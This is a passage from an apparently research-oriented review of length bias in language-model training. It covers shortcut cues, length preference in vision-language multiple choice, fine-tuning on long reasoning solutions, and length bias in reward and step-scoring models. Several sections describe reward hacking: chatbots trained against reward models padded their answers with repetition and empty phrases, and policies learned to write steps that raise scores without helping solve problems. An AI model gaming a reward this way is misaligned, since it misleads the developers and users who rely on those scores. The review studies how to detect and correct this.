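| Answers from 1 to 5, DPO | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Answers from 1 to 5, KTO | 80.0% | 75.1% |

The table gives only weak support to Shuieh and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning seems more prone to shortcuts in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning scored lower at both levels, but its accuracy rose when the cue became more common. The experiment had no condition without the cue, so the low scores could just as well come from the training method itself. Supervised fine-tuning also uses only the right solutions, so a model trained this way cannot learn from this data that a word separates right from wrong.

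Accuracy is also a weak test of whether a model has learned the word cue, because a model that has learned to write "number" in every solution can still do the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy dropped most in a question-answering task where the preferred response was "no answer", so the cue replaced the answer. When the share of such examples rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8% under supervised fine-tuning, but only from 30.9% to 28.4% under DPO. If length behaves similarly, a model could learn to pad its solutions without losing accuracy, and a benchmark score wouldn't reveal it.

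In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a cue in ordinary training data: the link between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. Using synthetic data, they showed that this link can lower the accuracy of OLMo-2 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on questions about entities. The grammatical pattern sometimes overrode the meaning of the prompt. So language models with extensive pretraining can still learn superficial cues, though length may be easier or harder to learn than a grammatical pattern.

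### When a longer answer option wins

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, varied length directly. They gave models that process both images and text a photograph and four descriptions, and the models had to choose the description that matched. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions so that all four were long, all four were short, or only the right one differed in length from the rest. The researchers then blurred the photographs to weaken the visual evidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs of birds, with the species names left out of the options, accuracy was:

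| Photographs | All options long | Right option short, others long | Right option long, others short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.9% | 26.6% | 93.4% |
| Blurred | 35.7% | 11.7% | 83.7% |

When the photographs were blurred and the right option was short, the model scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it usually chose one of the long wrong descriptions. The gap between the last two columns grew from 66.8 points to 72.0, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that the bias gets stronger when visual evidence is weak.

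The two-cue calculation suggests another reading for this case, in which length counts equally for clear and blurred photographs and blurring only weakens the evidence against it. When the accuracies are converted to log-odds, making the right option the long one instead of the short one adds 3.66 for both kinds of photograph. In six of the seven other combinations of model, dataset and option format tested, however, blurring also increased the effect of length on this scale. For the same model on photographs of dogs, with the breeds named, the effect rose from 2.28 to 3.04. The conversion is rough because it treats all questions as equally hard, but it suggests that blurring both weakens the evidence against length and makes length count for more.

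Larger and more advanced models also showed the preference for length. On the bird photographs without species names, GPT-4o scored 45.2% when the right option was short and 92.8% when it was long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% and 80.0%, respectively.

Length alone may not explain these differences. The long descriptions list more visible features than the short ones, so a model might choose them for their detail. Padding a description with empty words would separate the effect of length from that of detail. The models also only had to choose among finished options, and the researchers didn't control their training data. The experiment therefore shows that length or detail can outweigh weak evidence, but not that a correlation in the training data taught the models this preference.

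In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the preference for long options appeared later than the probing studies might suggest. Atabuzzaman and colleagues converted each layer's internal state into probabilities for the four options. On average, a long wrong option was more probable than the short right one from layer 14 onwards. A model can thus encode length in its early layers without using it to choose an answer until much later.

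## What do models fine-tuned on long solutions learn?

Models fine-tuned on long solutions mainly learn habits, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again when it fails. They often solve more problems than models fine-tuned on short solutions. But long solutions also tend to be for harder problems and contain more text to learn from, and the main comparisons of long and short training data don't separate these causes. Length alone isn't enough, because training on long solutions with their steps in random order brings no gain. The models also don't learn to write long solutions only for problems where length helps. In two studies, their wrong answers were more than three times as long as their right ones.

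### What can a student copy?

Supervised fine-tuning gives the student a problem x and a solution y, with no label for right or wrong. A survey of the method, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, gives the standard training loss, which for one example is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the solution and π is the probability that the student assigns to each one, given the problem and the tokens before it.

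The student model copies the length of the teacher's solutions step by step. At the end of each step, the teacher continues, starts a check with a word such as "Wait", or gives its answer. The student learns how often the teacher does each of these in similar situations, and these frequencies determine how long its own solutions are.

The loss doesn't measure which habits lead to right answers. In the earlier two-teacher example, the wordy teacher was right 90% of the time and the terse one 30%, and each wrote half of the solutions. A perfect imitator would write in the wordy style only half the time, despite that style's higher accuracy, and would be right 60% of the time overall. Correctness affects the student only through the choice of training solutions. Removing the wrong ones raises the wordy share to 75%, and the imitator's share would rise to match. A weaker student could copy this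 proportion without matching the wordy teacher's accuracy.

Yu, Guo and colleagues claim that training on long reasoning with this loss makes a model learn how problems are solved instead of relying on surface correlations. The formula doesn't guarantee that, because it counts every token equally. In a 12,000-token solution, a ten-token final answer accounts for less than 0.1% of the terms.

Counting every token equally in the loss also gives long examples more influence. A 12,000-token solution contributes eight times as many loss terms as a 1,500-token one, so in a mix with equal numbers of each, the long solutions supply 89% of the terms. Dividing each example's loss by its length removes this weighting, but the student model still trains on eight times as much text per long solution. An experiment that compares equal numbers of long and short solutions therefore also varies the amount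 of training text.

### The case for long solutions

According to the survey, researchers commonly believe that models benefit from training on longer solutions. *SELECT2REASON* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies behind this view, sorted about 196,000 correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions from OpenR1-Math-220k by length. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on the longest, middle or shortest 2%, 5% or 10%.

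At every size, the longest solutions produced the best student and the shortest produced the worst. Training on the shortest ones barely improved the model on AIME 2024 and made it worse on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Yang and colleagues also compared the longest 10% with other ways of choosing the same number of solutions:

| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 9.0% | 10.6% | 55.8% |
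| Random 10% | 33.1% | 26.7% | 75.3% |
| 10% with the hardest problems | 41.0% | 31.2% | 78.7% |
| Longest 10% | 42.5% | 31.2% | 80.5% |
| All 196,000 | 46.5% | 35.2% | 81.6% |

Training on the longest tenth of the collection gave the student 84% to 96% of the gain from training on the whole collection, depending on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues' selection method ranks solutions by length and difficulty. It worked best when length had three times the weight of difficulty, but it beat selecting by length alone by only 0.3 to 2.3 points on these benchmarks.

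Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, tried to hold difficulty fixed. They grouped equally difficult problems by solution length (about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens) and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on 300 examples from each group. From the shortest group to the longest, accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93% on MATH-500 and from 56.9% to over 63% on GPQA Diamond, an average gain of roughly two points per doubling of length on both benchmarks.

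### Longer reasoning, harder problems or more text?

In Shen and colleagues' test, 300 examples of 1,500 tokens total 450,000 tokens, while 300 examples of 12,000 tokens total 3.6 million. A fairer comparison would include a set of 2,400 short examples, which would also total 3.6 million tokens. Without it, the test can't distinguish the benefit of longer reasoning from the benefit of more training text.

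Yang and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because each student made three passes through its examples regardless of their length. But one of their results suggests that the amount of text isn't the whole explanation. A student trained on the shortest 10% of solutions instead of the shortest 2% had five times as many examples but still gained little or nothing.

The shortest solutions were short for reasons that would make them poor training material anyway. One adds 6 and 4 and then adds 30, and others have an empty reasoning section. Comparing the middle and longest solutions avoids most of these cases, but the longest solutions probably still answer harder problems. Selecting by difficulty gave nearly the same results as selecting by length, so both may work for the same reason.

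Shen and colleagues argue that length matters more than difficulty, and tested this in two further experiments. In the first, they created long problems with several easy parts and difficult problems with a single question, and matched the lengths of the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 after training on the long problems and 10% after training on the difficult ones, a difference of one correct answer on the 30-problem test.

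The long problems may also have been hard, because the prompt that generated them specified a solution method that isn't immediately obvious and a bottleneck that requires deep thought. If both sets were hard, similar scores are weak evidence about whether difficulty matters.

The second experiment compared training on pairs of unrelated problems, each pair joined into one example, with training on single difficult problems. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 in both cases. Neither experiment varied length, so the results can't show that length helps. At most, they show that difficulty adds little when length is equal.

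Joining problems could test length more directly, because it makes an example longer without changing either solution. Shen and colleagues used this method to build Long1K, a set of 1,000 examples. Of these, 800 join two mathematics problems from a set of checked DeepSeek-R1 solutions, and 200 are single problems that reduce the student's dependence on the joined format. The following table compares the resulting model, Long1K-32B, with two others trained on about as many examples:

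| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long1K-32B | 95.6% | 50.7% | 53.3% | 71.1% |
| LIMO | 94.8% | 57.1% | 49.3% | 66.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 64.7% | 49.3% | 60.1% |

Long1K-32B did best on three of the four benchmarks, but on AIME 2024 it scored 14 points below s1.1-32B, a difference of about four problems. The models also trained on different problems, so we can't attribute the gains or the loss entirely to joining. The evaluation lacks a model trained on the same problems and solutions without joining them.

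The joined examples also don't isolate the effect of joining. Each is about 32,000 tokens long and contains two solutions, so the solutions must average about 16,000 tokens. Long1K therefore consists largely of solutions that were already long before they were joined.

### Training on damaged solutions

Another way to find out what students learn is to damage the training solutions and see which kinds of damage lower their scores. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with altered versions of the data. Each score below is an average over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

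| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
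| All reasoning steps affected by insertions | 44.5% |

Shuffling is the most useful test of length because it rearranges the steps without removing any text. The student still trained on long solutions, but the gain of 9.6 points disappeared. All three changes to the steps, including shuffling, left the final write-up after the reasoning intact, so an intact write-up wasn't enough to produce the gain either.

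After training on solutions with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the student also imitated the style of careful reasoning without becoming more accurate. Its answers were nine times as long as the original model's, and it used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, but it scored 3.2 points lower than before training.

Training on solutions with wrong answers, by contrast, kept two-thirds of the gain. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters much more than the content of individual steps. They also found that updating fewer than 5% of the student's parameters worked about as well as updating all of them, which suggests that the student was learning to use abilities it already had.

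The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker than it looks from the scores. A solution with a wrong final answer can consist mostly of sound steps. In the digit test, randomizing 70% of the digits also removes less information than the figure implies. Each replacement is drawn from 0 to 9, so the original digit still appears in its place 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the 70%), while each other digit appears only 7% of the time. The original digit is still the most likely one in each position, which may be why the score was still 62.0% at this level and fell to 2.7% when every digit was random.

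The averages are also sensitive to a few AIME problems. Three problems on AIME 2024 account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point difference between right and wrong solutions. The effect of shuffling is more reliable, because shuffling lowered accuracy by more than seven points on each of the four benchmarks.

### How long are the students' own answers?

If students copied length exactly, those trained on 12,000-token solutions would write eight times as much as those trained on 1,500-token ones. In Shen and colleagues' test on MATH-500, they wrote only about twice as much:

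| Length of training solutions | Mean tokens, right answers | Mean tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2,148 | 8,247 |
| 12,000 | 4,716 | 15,695 |

Both students wrote far more when they were wrong. The student trained on short solutions gave wrong answers more than five times as long as its training examples, so it can't have copied that length from them. The words "but" and "wait" made up almost 9% of the text in those answers, compared with about 2% in its right ones. In the other student's answers, the share was about 2% whether right or wrong. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that training on longer solutions keeps reasoning orderly even when it fails. The student trained on short solutions may simply have got stuck, repeatedly rechecking its work without making progress.

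Yang and colleagues found that students trained on their selected long solutions wrote shorter answers on AIME 2025 than students trained on random ones, and used fewer words such as "wait". More generally, their stronger students wrote less. The researchers report that a small random sample teaches only shallow reasoning, which leads to repetition. A student that learns to solve more problems can stop sooner, which can outweigh its tendency to imitate long solutions.

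Palod's maze experiment used grids of 30 by 30 cells and the A* search algorithm, which combines the distance travelled so far with an estimate of the distance left. The length of the algorithm's written search measures how much work each maze requires, whereas in ordinary mathematics nobody knows exactly how long a solution needs to be.

A model with about 380 million parameters was trained from random weights on 500,000 such searches. Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its output was longer for mazes that required more work. On mazes with a very different layout, output length was no longer related to the work required.

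The model did worst on grids with no walls, solving only five of 100. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod concludes that length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much work it requires.

The low accuracy suggests that length follows difficulty on familiar mazes because the model has learned the algorithm for solving them. A model that reproduces the algorithm correctly will produce the right length, because the algorithm determines every step. Once the model makes mistakes, the length no longer has to match the maze. This result may not fully apply to language models, which have seen many kinds of problems before fine-tuning, but their long wrong answers look similar.

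### Solutions that branch too often

Training on longer solutions can also make student models worse. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b to about 500,000 mathematics problems that both teacher models had solved correctly. DeepSeek-R1's solutions were longer, with about 260 steps each in a sample of 100 problems, compared with 113 for gpt-oss-120b's.

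The students trained on the shorter solutions did better on average over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Truncation doesn't explain the gap, because students trained on DeepSeek-R1 still did worse when Li, Xi and colleagues raised the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for three of the students. Those trained on DeepSeek-R1 also had a lower training loss, so training loss is a poor guide to how much a student gains. Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the lower loss to a larger share of routine, predictable tokens, a dilution similar to the one behind step-length confounding.

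They attribute the gap in accuracy to how the teachers reason. A language model labelled each step in the sample, and 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. After proposing one idea, DeepSeek-R1 immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 often dropped an idea before working out what followed from it, and Qwen3-8B learned to do the same.

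If many of these branches are useless, removing steps should do little harm. Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every solution and retrained the student models. Those trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions lost more accuracy than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, which lost little and improved on some benchmarks.

They then removed the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that branched most, using two measures of branching. The first was how many more steps DeepSeek-R1 took than gpt-oss-120b on the same problem, as a share of DeepSeek-R1's steps. The second was the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". For comparison, they also trained students on data without the longest 20% of solutions.

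| Solutions removed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| 20% with the most extra steps | 58.4% | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| 20% with the most branching words | 59.4% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| Longest 20% | 54.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

Removing the longest solutions from the training data lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.9 points compared with training on the full set. Its score was also 3.9 or 4.9 points lower than after removing the same number of heavily branching solutions, depending on the measure of branching. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the longest solutions lowered the score by 5.1 points compared with the full set, or 6.5 points with the higher limit.

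Having fewer examples doesn't explain these losses. The total number of training steps stayed the same, and when Li, Xi and colleagues removed the 20% of solutions with the fewest branching words, the scores fell by only 0.4 to 1.0 points.

In the study, the teacher with shorter solutions produced better students, but removing the longest solutions made students worse. These results are compatible because only the first comparison kept the problems the same. The extra length of DeepSeek-R1's solutions therefore didn't come from harder problems. Among DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, however, the longest mostly answer the hardest problems, so removing them removes those problems too. In line with this, Qwen3-8B lost 7.1 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.8 on the easier MATH-500. Removing long solutions while keeping shorter ones to the same problems would show how much of the loss comes from the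 missing problems.

### Mixing long and short solutions

Shortening the solutions instead of removing them keeps the hard problems in the training set. In *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this with s1K-1.1, a version of s1K with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They had another model shorten each solution while keeping its main steps and checks in the same order. Then they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the long solutions, the short ones or both.

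| Training solutions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | 92.4% | 53.3% | 59.1% |
| Short only | 82.6% | 16.7% | 49.0% |
| Both | 94.6% | 60.0% | 61.1% |

The student trained on both long and short solutions saw as many examples as the one trained only on long solutions, but with 41% less text per example. Its answers were also 48% shorter on average. Its gains in accuracy amount to 11 problems on MATH-500, two on AIME 2024 and four on GPQA Diamond, which is too few to establish that training on the mixture improves accuracy. The results do show that a student can do about as well with much less training text.

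Fine-tuning on the short solutions alone did not measurably improve the student model. Li, Cao and colleagues report that the same model scored 84.8% on MATH-500 and 16.7% on AIME 2024 before any fine-tuning. The lack of improvement is a problem for the view that only structure matters, since the short solutions were supposed to preserve the structure. The rewriting may have failed to preserve it, or may have removed the details that made it useful.

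How the rewriting model shortened the solutions also mattered. Yu, Yuan and colleagues asked it for the shortest possible version with only the key information. A student trained on those versions and the long solutions scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.0% for a student whose training included the same long solutions but not the shortest versions, so the shortest versions hurt performance.

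During training, the prompt asked for "detailed" thinking with each long solution and "brief" thinking with each short one. The student learned to follow these words when choosing a length. On AIME 2024, its answers had an average length of 4,490 after "brief" and 53,107 after "detailed". The scores above come from a third prompt, absent from training, that asked for "appropriate" thinking, and its answers averaged 40,251. (The study reports lengths in tokens but labels one chart as string length, so these may be characters.)

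Even with this prompt, the student's wrong answers were on average 3.58 times as long as its right ones. This figure pools three benchmarks of different difficulty, so some of the gap comes from harder questions. Still, the mixture made answers shorter overall without teaching the student to stop when more writing wouldn't help.

### What explains the gains?

More training text alone doesn't explain the gains. Shuffled solutions contain as much text as correct ones but produce no improvement, and the student trained on both long and short solutions did about as well as the one trained only on long solutions, despite training on 41% less text. In Shen and colleagues' test, the amount of text increased eightfold, which could still account for part of the rise.

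Length alone doesn't explain these results either, since shuffled solutions are long and gpt-oss-120b's shorter solutions produced better students than DeepSeek-R1's. But very short solutions leave out something students need, most plausibly a coherent record of working through a hard problem, including what the teacher did when an approach failed. Such a record takes space, which would explain why the longest solutions in a collection are often the most useful, up to a point. The need for a coherent record may also explain why excessive branching is harmful, since the extra text records ideas the teacher never worked through.

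Structure is therefore the best-supported explanation, though researchers use the word for different things. Shuffling a solution's steps destroys their logical order, while frequent branching wastes effort but leaves the order intact. A student model could need coherent steps in its training data but no particular pattern of checks and fresh attempts.

A direct test would use one teacher to generate correct solutions of different lengths to the same problems, then train a separate student on each length, with the same total number of tokens for each. None of these studies did this. As far as they show, developers who select training data by length are using it as a proxy for hard problems and thorough reasoning. The proxy works in collections such as OpenR1-Math-220k, where long solutions tend to come with both, but selecting by length would also pick solutions that are long only because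 of padding or aimless branching.

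## Why do reward models and verifiers favour longer solutions?

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to score longer answers higher. Models that score the steps of mathematics solutions also score a step higher when researchers lengthen it without changing its logic. The cause is less clear, but length may predict correctness in the training labels, or the scorers may score plausible text too highly. Either way, a model trained to raise such scores can learn to write steps that don't help solve the problem.

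### How a step scorer learns and chooses

A step scorer, or process reward model, needs a label for every step of its training solutions. Human annotators supplied the labels for PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 judgements on solutions to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd, a collection of about 400,000, uses automatic labels. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled their own data by the same method in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had a model finish each solution eight times from every step, and counted the step as correct if at least one ending reached the right answer.

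If the scorer gives a step the score r, and the label y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$-\,y\ln r-(1-y)\ln(1-r).$$

Scoring a correct step at 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5. The loss doesn't depend on why the score is high, so a model can lower it by using length whenever length predicts the labels.

In best-of-n selection, a solution's score is usually the lowest score among its steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on PRM800K and used an approximation of this rule to choose among 1,024 answers to each question. Accuracy on MATH was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer.

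The rule for combining step scores affects whether longer steps or extra steps can raise a solution's score. When the solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, adding a step can't raise that score and may reduce it, but lengthening the existing steps can raise it if the scorer favours long steps. When developers add the step scores together, extra steps can also raise the score.

### From taste to correctness

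Length bias first became a known problem in reward models for chatbots. These models learn from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If people choose the longer answer more often than not, scoring long answers higher reduces this loss.

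Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on preferences for helpful and harmless replies, then had it score 4,000 chatbot answers. Scores rose strongly with length. The answers also differed in content, so some of the longer ones may have deserved their higher scores.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots against reward models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), the chatbots' answers got longer during training, with repeated statements and empty phrases, and length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. The survey suggests that human raters struggle to judge complex answers and take length as a sign of thoroughness.

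Preference labels can partly measure length. If people prefer longer answers, a reward model that favours them is predicting its labels correctly, even though the developer wanted something else. Correctness labels shouldn't depend on length, since padding doesn't make a step more correct.

A scorer trained on correctness could still learn to favour length. Long steps may be correct more often in its training data, or annotators may judge steps that look thorough more leniently. Length may also be partly a real sign of correctness, since Zheng and colleagues note that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

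### Longer steps with the same logic

In the padding test described earlier, Zheng and colleagues repeated the text of steps or had another model reword it at greater length, and the steps then scored higher. However, they plot the result for the reworded steps without reporting an average increase, so the size of the bias is hard to judge.

They also checked 300 reworded passages by hand and found that 95.3% kept their meaning. If each step of a six-step solution has a 4.7% chance of changing in meaning, about 25% of solutions will have at least one such change. Some reworded solutions may therefore have scored higher because they became clearer or more correct. Repeating a step word for word avoids this problem.

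Zheng and colleagues describe the bias with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects:

- The step determines its own correctness, which affects the score. This is the intended path.
- The step also determines its own length, which affects the score separately. This is the path they want to remove.
- Other features, such as fluency, can affect the score too, though they consider this effect minor.

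They call length a confounding factor, but in this graph it is a mediator, because the step affects length and length affects the score. They acknowledge that there may be a true confounder, such as problem difficulty, but don't identify one.

The graph leads to a definition of the score they want. Let P(c, n, ℓ) be the score of a step with correctness c, other features n and length ℓ, and let c* and n* be reference values that remove the step's content. The part of the score that doesn't come from length is then

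$$P(c,n,\ell)-P(c^*,n^*,\ell).$$

It is the step's score minus the score of an equally long text with no reasoning. No dataset contains correctness labels for such texts, so the second score has to be estimated.

### The three-part correction

CoLD, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, combines a length penalty, a small model called the *bias estimator*, and joint training of that model with the scorer. The corrected score of a step x is

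$$r^*(x)=r(x)\,s(x)-c\,s(x)-\alpha\,\ell(x).$$

Here r(x) is the ordinary score and s(x) is the bias estimator's output, a number between 0 and 1 that should rise with length. The product r(x)s(x) stands for the first term of the definition above. The other two terms together stand for the score that would come from length alone. The constant c sets the strength of the estimator's correction, α sets the penalty per token, and ℓ(x) is the number of tokens in the step.

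The formula is easier to interpret as (r − c)s − αℓ. A setting of c = 1.1 generally worked well, and since r is never above 1, r − c is then always negative. A longer step has a larger s and therefore a lower corrected score, unless its ordinary score is enough higher to make up for it. The following invented steps use c = 1.1 and α = 0.0001:

| Step | Ordinary score r | Estimator s | Tokens | Corrected score |
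|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 0.90 | 0.4 | 40 | −0.084 |
| Right, padded | 0.94 | 0.6 | 80 | −0.104 |
| Wrong, short | 0.30 | 0.4 | 40 | −0.324 |
| Wrong, padded | 0.40 | 0.6 | 80 | −0.428 |

Padding raises the ordinary scores of both steps but lowers their corrected scores, and the right steps still rank above the wrong ones. An ideal correction would give each padded step the same score as its short version. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so the correction can replace a preference for long steps with a preference for short ones.

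The bias estimator should measure the effect of length, not the quality of the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a random offset of up to 5 in either direction to each token's ID in the estimator's input, which replaces many tokens with unrelated ones but keeps the length the same. Without this step, accuracy on MATH-500 was two points lower. They attribute the drop to the estimator also picking up signs of good reasoning, which were then removed from the score along with the length bias.

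Joint training uses the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy}+0.1\,\rho_r^2-0.5\,\rho_b^2,$$

where $\rho_r$ is the correlation between the scorer's output and step length, and $\rho_b$ is the same correlation for the bias estimator. The cross-entropy term fits the product of the two outputs to the correctness labels. The other terms push the scorer's correlation with length towards zero and strengthen the estimator's. This could remove useful information as well. If long steps really are wrong more often in some dataset, an accurate scorer's output should correlate with length.

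### How much does the correction help?

Zheng and colleagues tested the correction using best-of-16 selection on MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, a set of variations on GSM8K problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated the solutions in this table, and the lengths are averages for the chosen solutions.

| Scorer | MATH-500 accuracy | Length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
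| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Method of Shen and colleagues (2023) | 45.8% | 436 | 72.5% | 303 |
| CoLD without joint training | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| CoLD | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

The third row uses a correction from the chatbot study, which trains a large reward model alongside a small one meant to absorb the length bias, then discards the small one.

CoLD's gain on MATH-500 is 22 problems. The plain length penalty made the chosen solutions shorter but not more accurate. (A second table in the paper lists the plain penalty's accuracy as 43.2%, but the average printed beside it matches 44.8%.) When Zheng and colleagues strengthened the penalty in the full method by raising its weight, α, from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy fell to 38.8%. At α = 0.1, ten extra tokens change the score by one point, which is about the gap between a perfect step and a hopeless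 one.

Of the 16 candidates, eight were the model's original solutions and eight were padded copies of them. A padded copy normally has the same answer as its original, so choosing the original instead reduces the average length without affecting accuracy. Part of the fall in average length from 556 to 313 therefore comes from how Zheng and colleagues built the test. The gain in accuracy must come from choosing a different original solution, or a copy of one, but ordinary candidates might contain less padding to correct for.

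The gains were also smaller for two weaker solvers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 37.0% to 37.2% for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 30.4% to 31.4% for MuggleMath-13B, although the chosen solutions became much shorter. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.6%.

ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, gives some evidence that doesn't depend on padded copies. CoLD averaged 60.9 on it, while Cheng and colleagues reached 57.5 with a scorer of the same size, also built on a Qwen2.5-Math model and trained on PRM800K. But the two scorers' training differed in other ways, and Zheng and colleagues' comparison doesn't include their own scorer without the correction.

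### Did the labels teach the preference?

The padding test shows that a scorer responds to length, but it doesn't show that the scorer learned this from a correlation in the training labels. Zheng and colleagues state that the labels are biased towards verbose steps, but they don't measure how often long and short steps receive each label.

PRM800K and Math-Shepherd are both public, so researchers can group the steps by length and calculate the share labelled correct in each group. If the share doesn't rise with length, the labels are an unlikely source of the preference for longer steps. If it does rise, the labels are a plausible source, but establishing the cause requires training a second scorer on a sample in which right and wrong steps have the same lengths. If that scorer still favours padded steps, the preference must have another source.

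When choosing among the same Llama solutions to MATH-500, Zheng and colleagues' scorer trained on PRM800K picked solutions averaging 556 tokens, while one trained on Math-Shepherd picked solutions averaging 459. Training evidently affects how strongly a scorer favours longer solutions. But different teams built these two scorers, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the labels caused the difference.

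*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that these models over-credit plausible wrong steps, which offers a rival explanation. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the whole solutions are. These figures are compatible, because if each step had an independent 73.1% chance of being correct, only about 15% of six-step solutions would contain no mistake. Because most steps are correct, a scorer that can't tell whether a step is sound minimises its loss by leaning towards "correct".

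The paper compares how often scorers accept right and wrong steps on PRMBench, a collection of solutions with known errors:

| Scorer | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

Over-crediting is severe in the first two, but GenPRM-7B accepts only about a quarter of wrong steps. However, it also rejects almost half of the right ones.

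Automatic labelling can make the imbalance worse when it marks a step "correct" if at least one of eight sampled completions reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from a certain mistake a quarter of the time, at least one of the eight will be right about 90% of the time ($1-0.75^8$), so the wrong step will usually get a "correct" label.

Over-crediting would favour longer solutions only if it increased with length. If a scorer raised every score by the same amount, the short and padded versions of a step would still tie. Over-crediting could increase with length if the scorer treats each additional plausible sentence as further evidence that the step is correct. A mistake takes up the same few tokens however long the step becomes, so padding could dilute it. Similarly, long steps dilute their improbable first tokens when developers select data by average log probability.

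Training on equal numbers of right and wrong steps should weaken the preference for length if over-crediting causes it, while matching the lengths of right and wrong steps should weaken it if the label correlation is the cause. Both causes could contribute, and their importance may vary between scorers. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models do worse when the right answer is padded, which suggests that a preference for length isn't inevitable.

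### The cost of accepting wrong steps

Over-crediting limits what best-of-n selection can achieve, whether or not it also causes length bias. Suppose a share p of a model's solutions are right, and a scorer that outputs only "pass" or "fail" passes all of them along with a share a of the wrong ones. As the number of candidates grows, the probability of choosing a right solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}.$$

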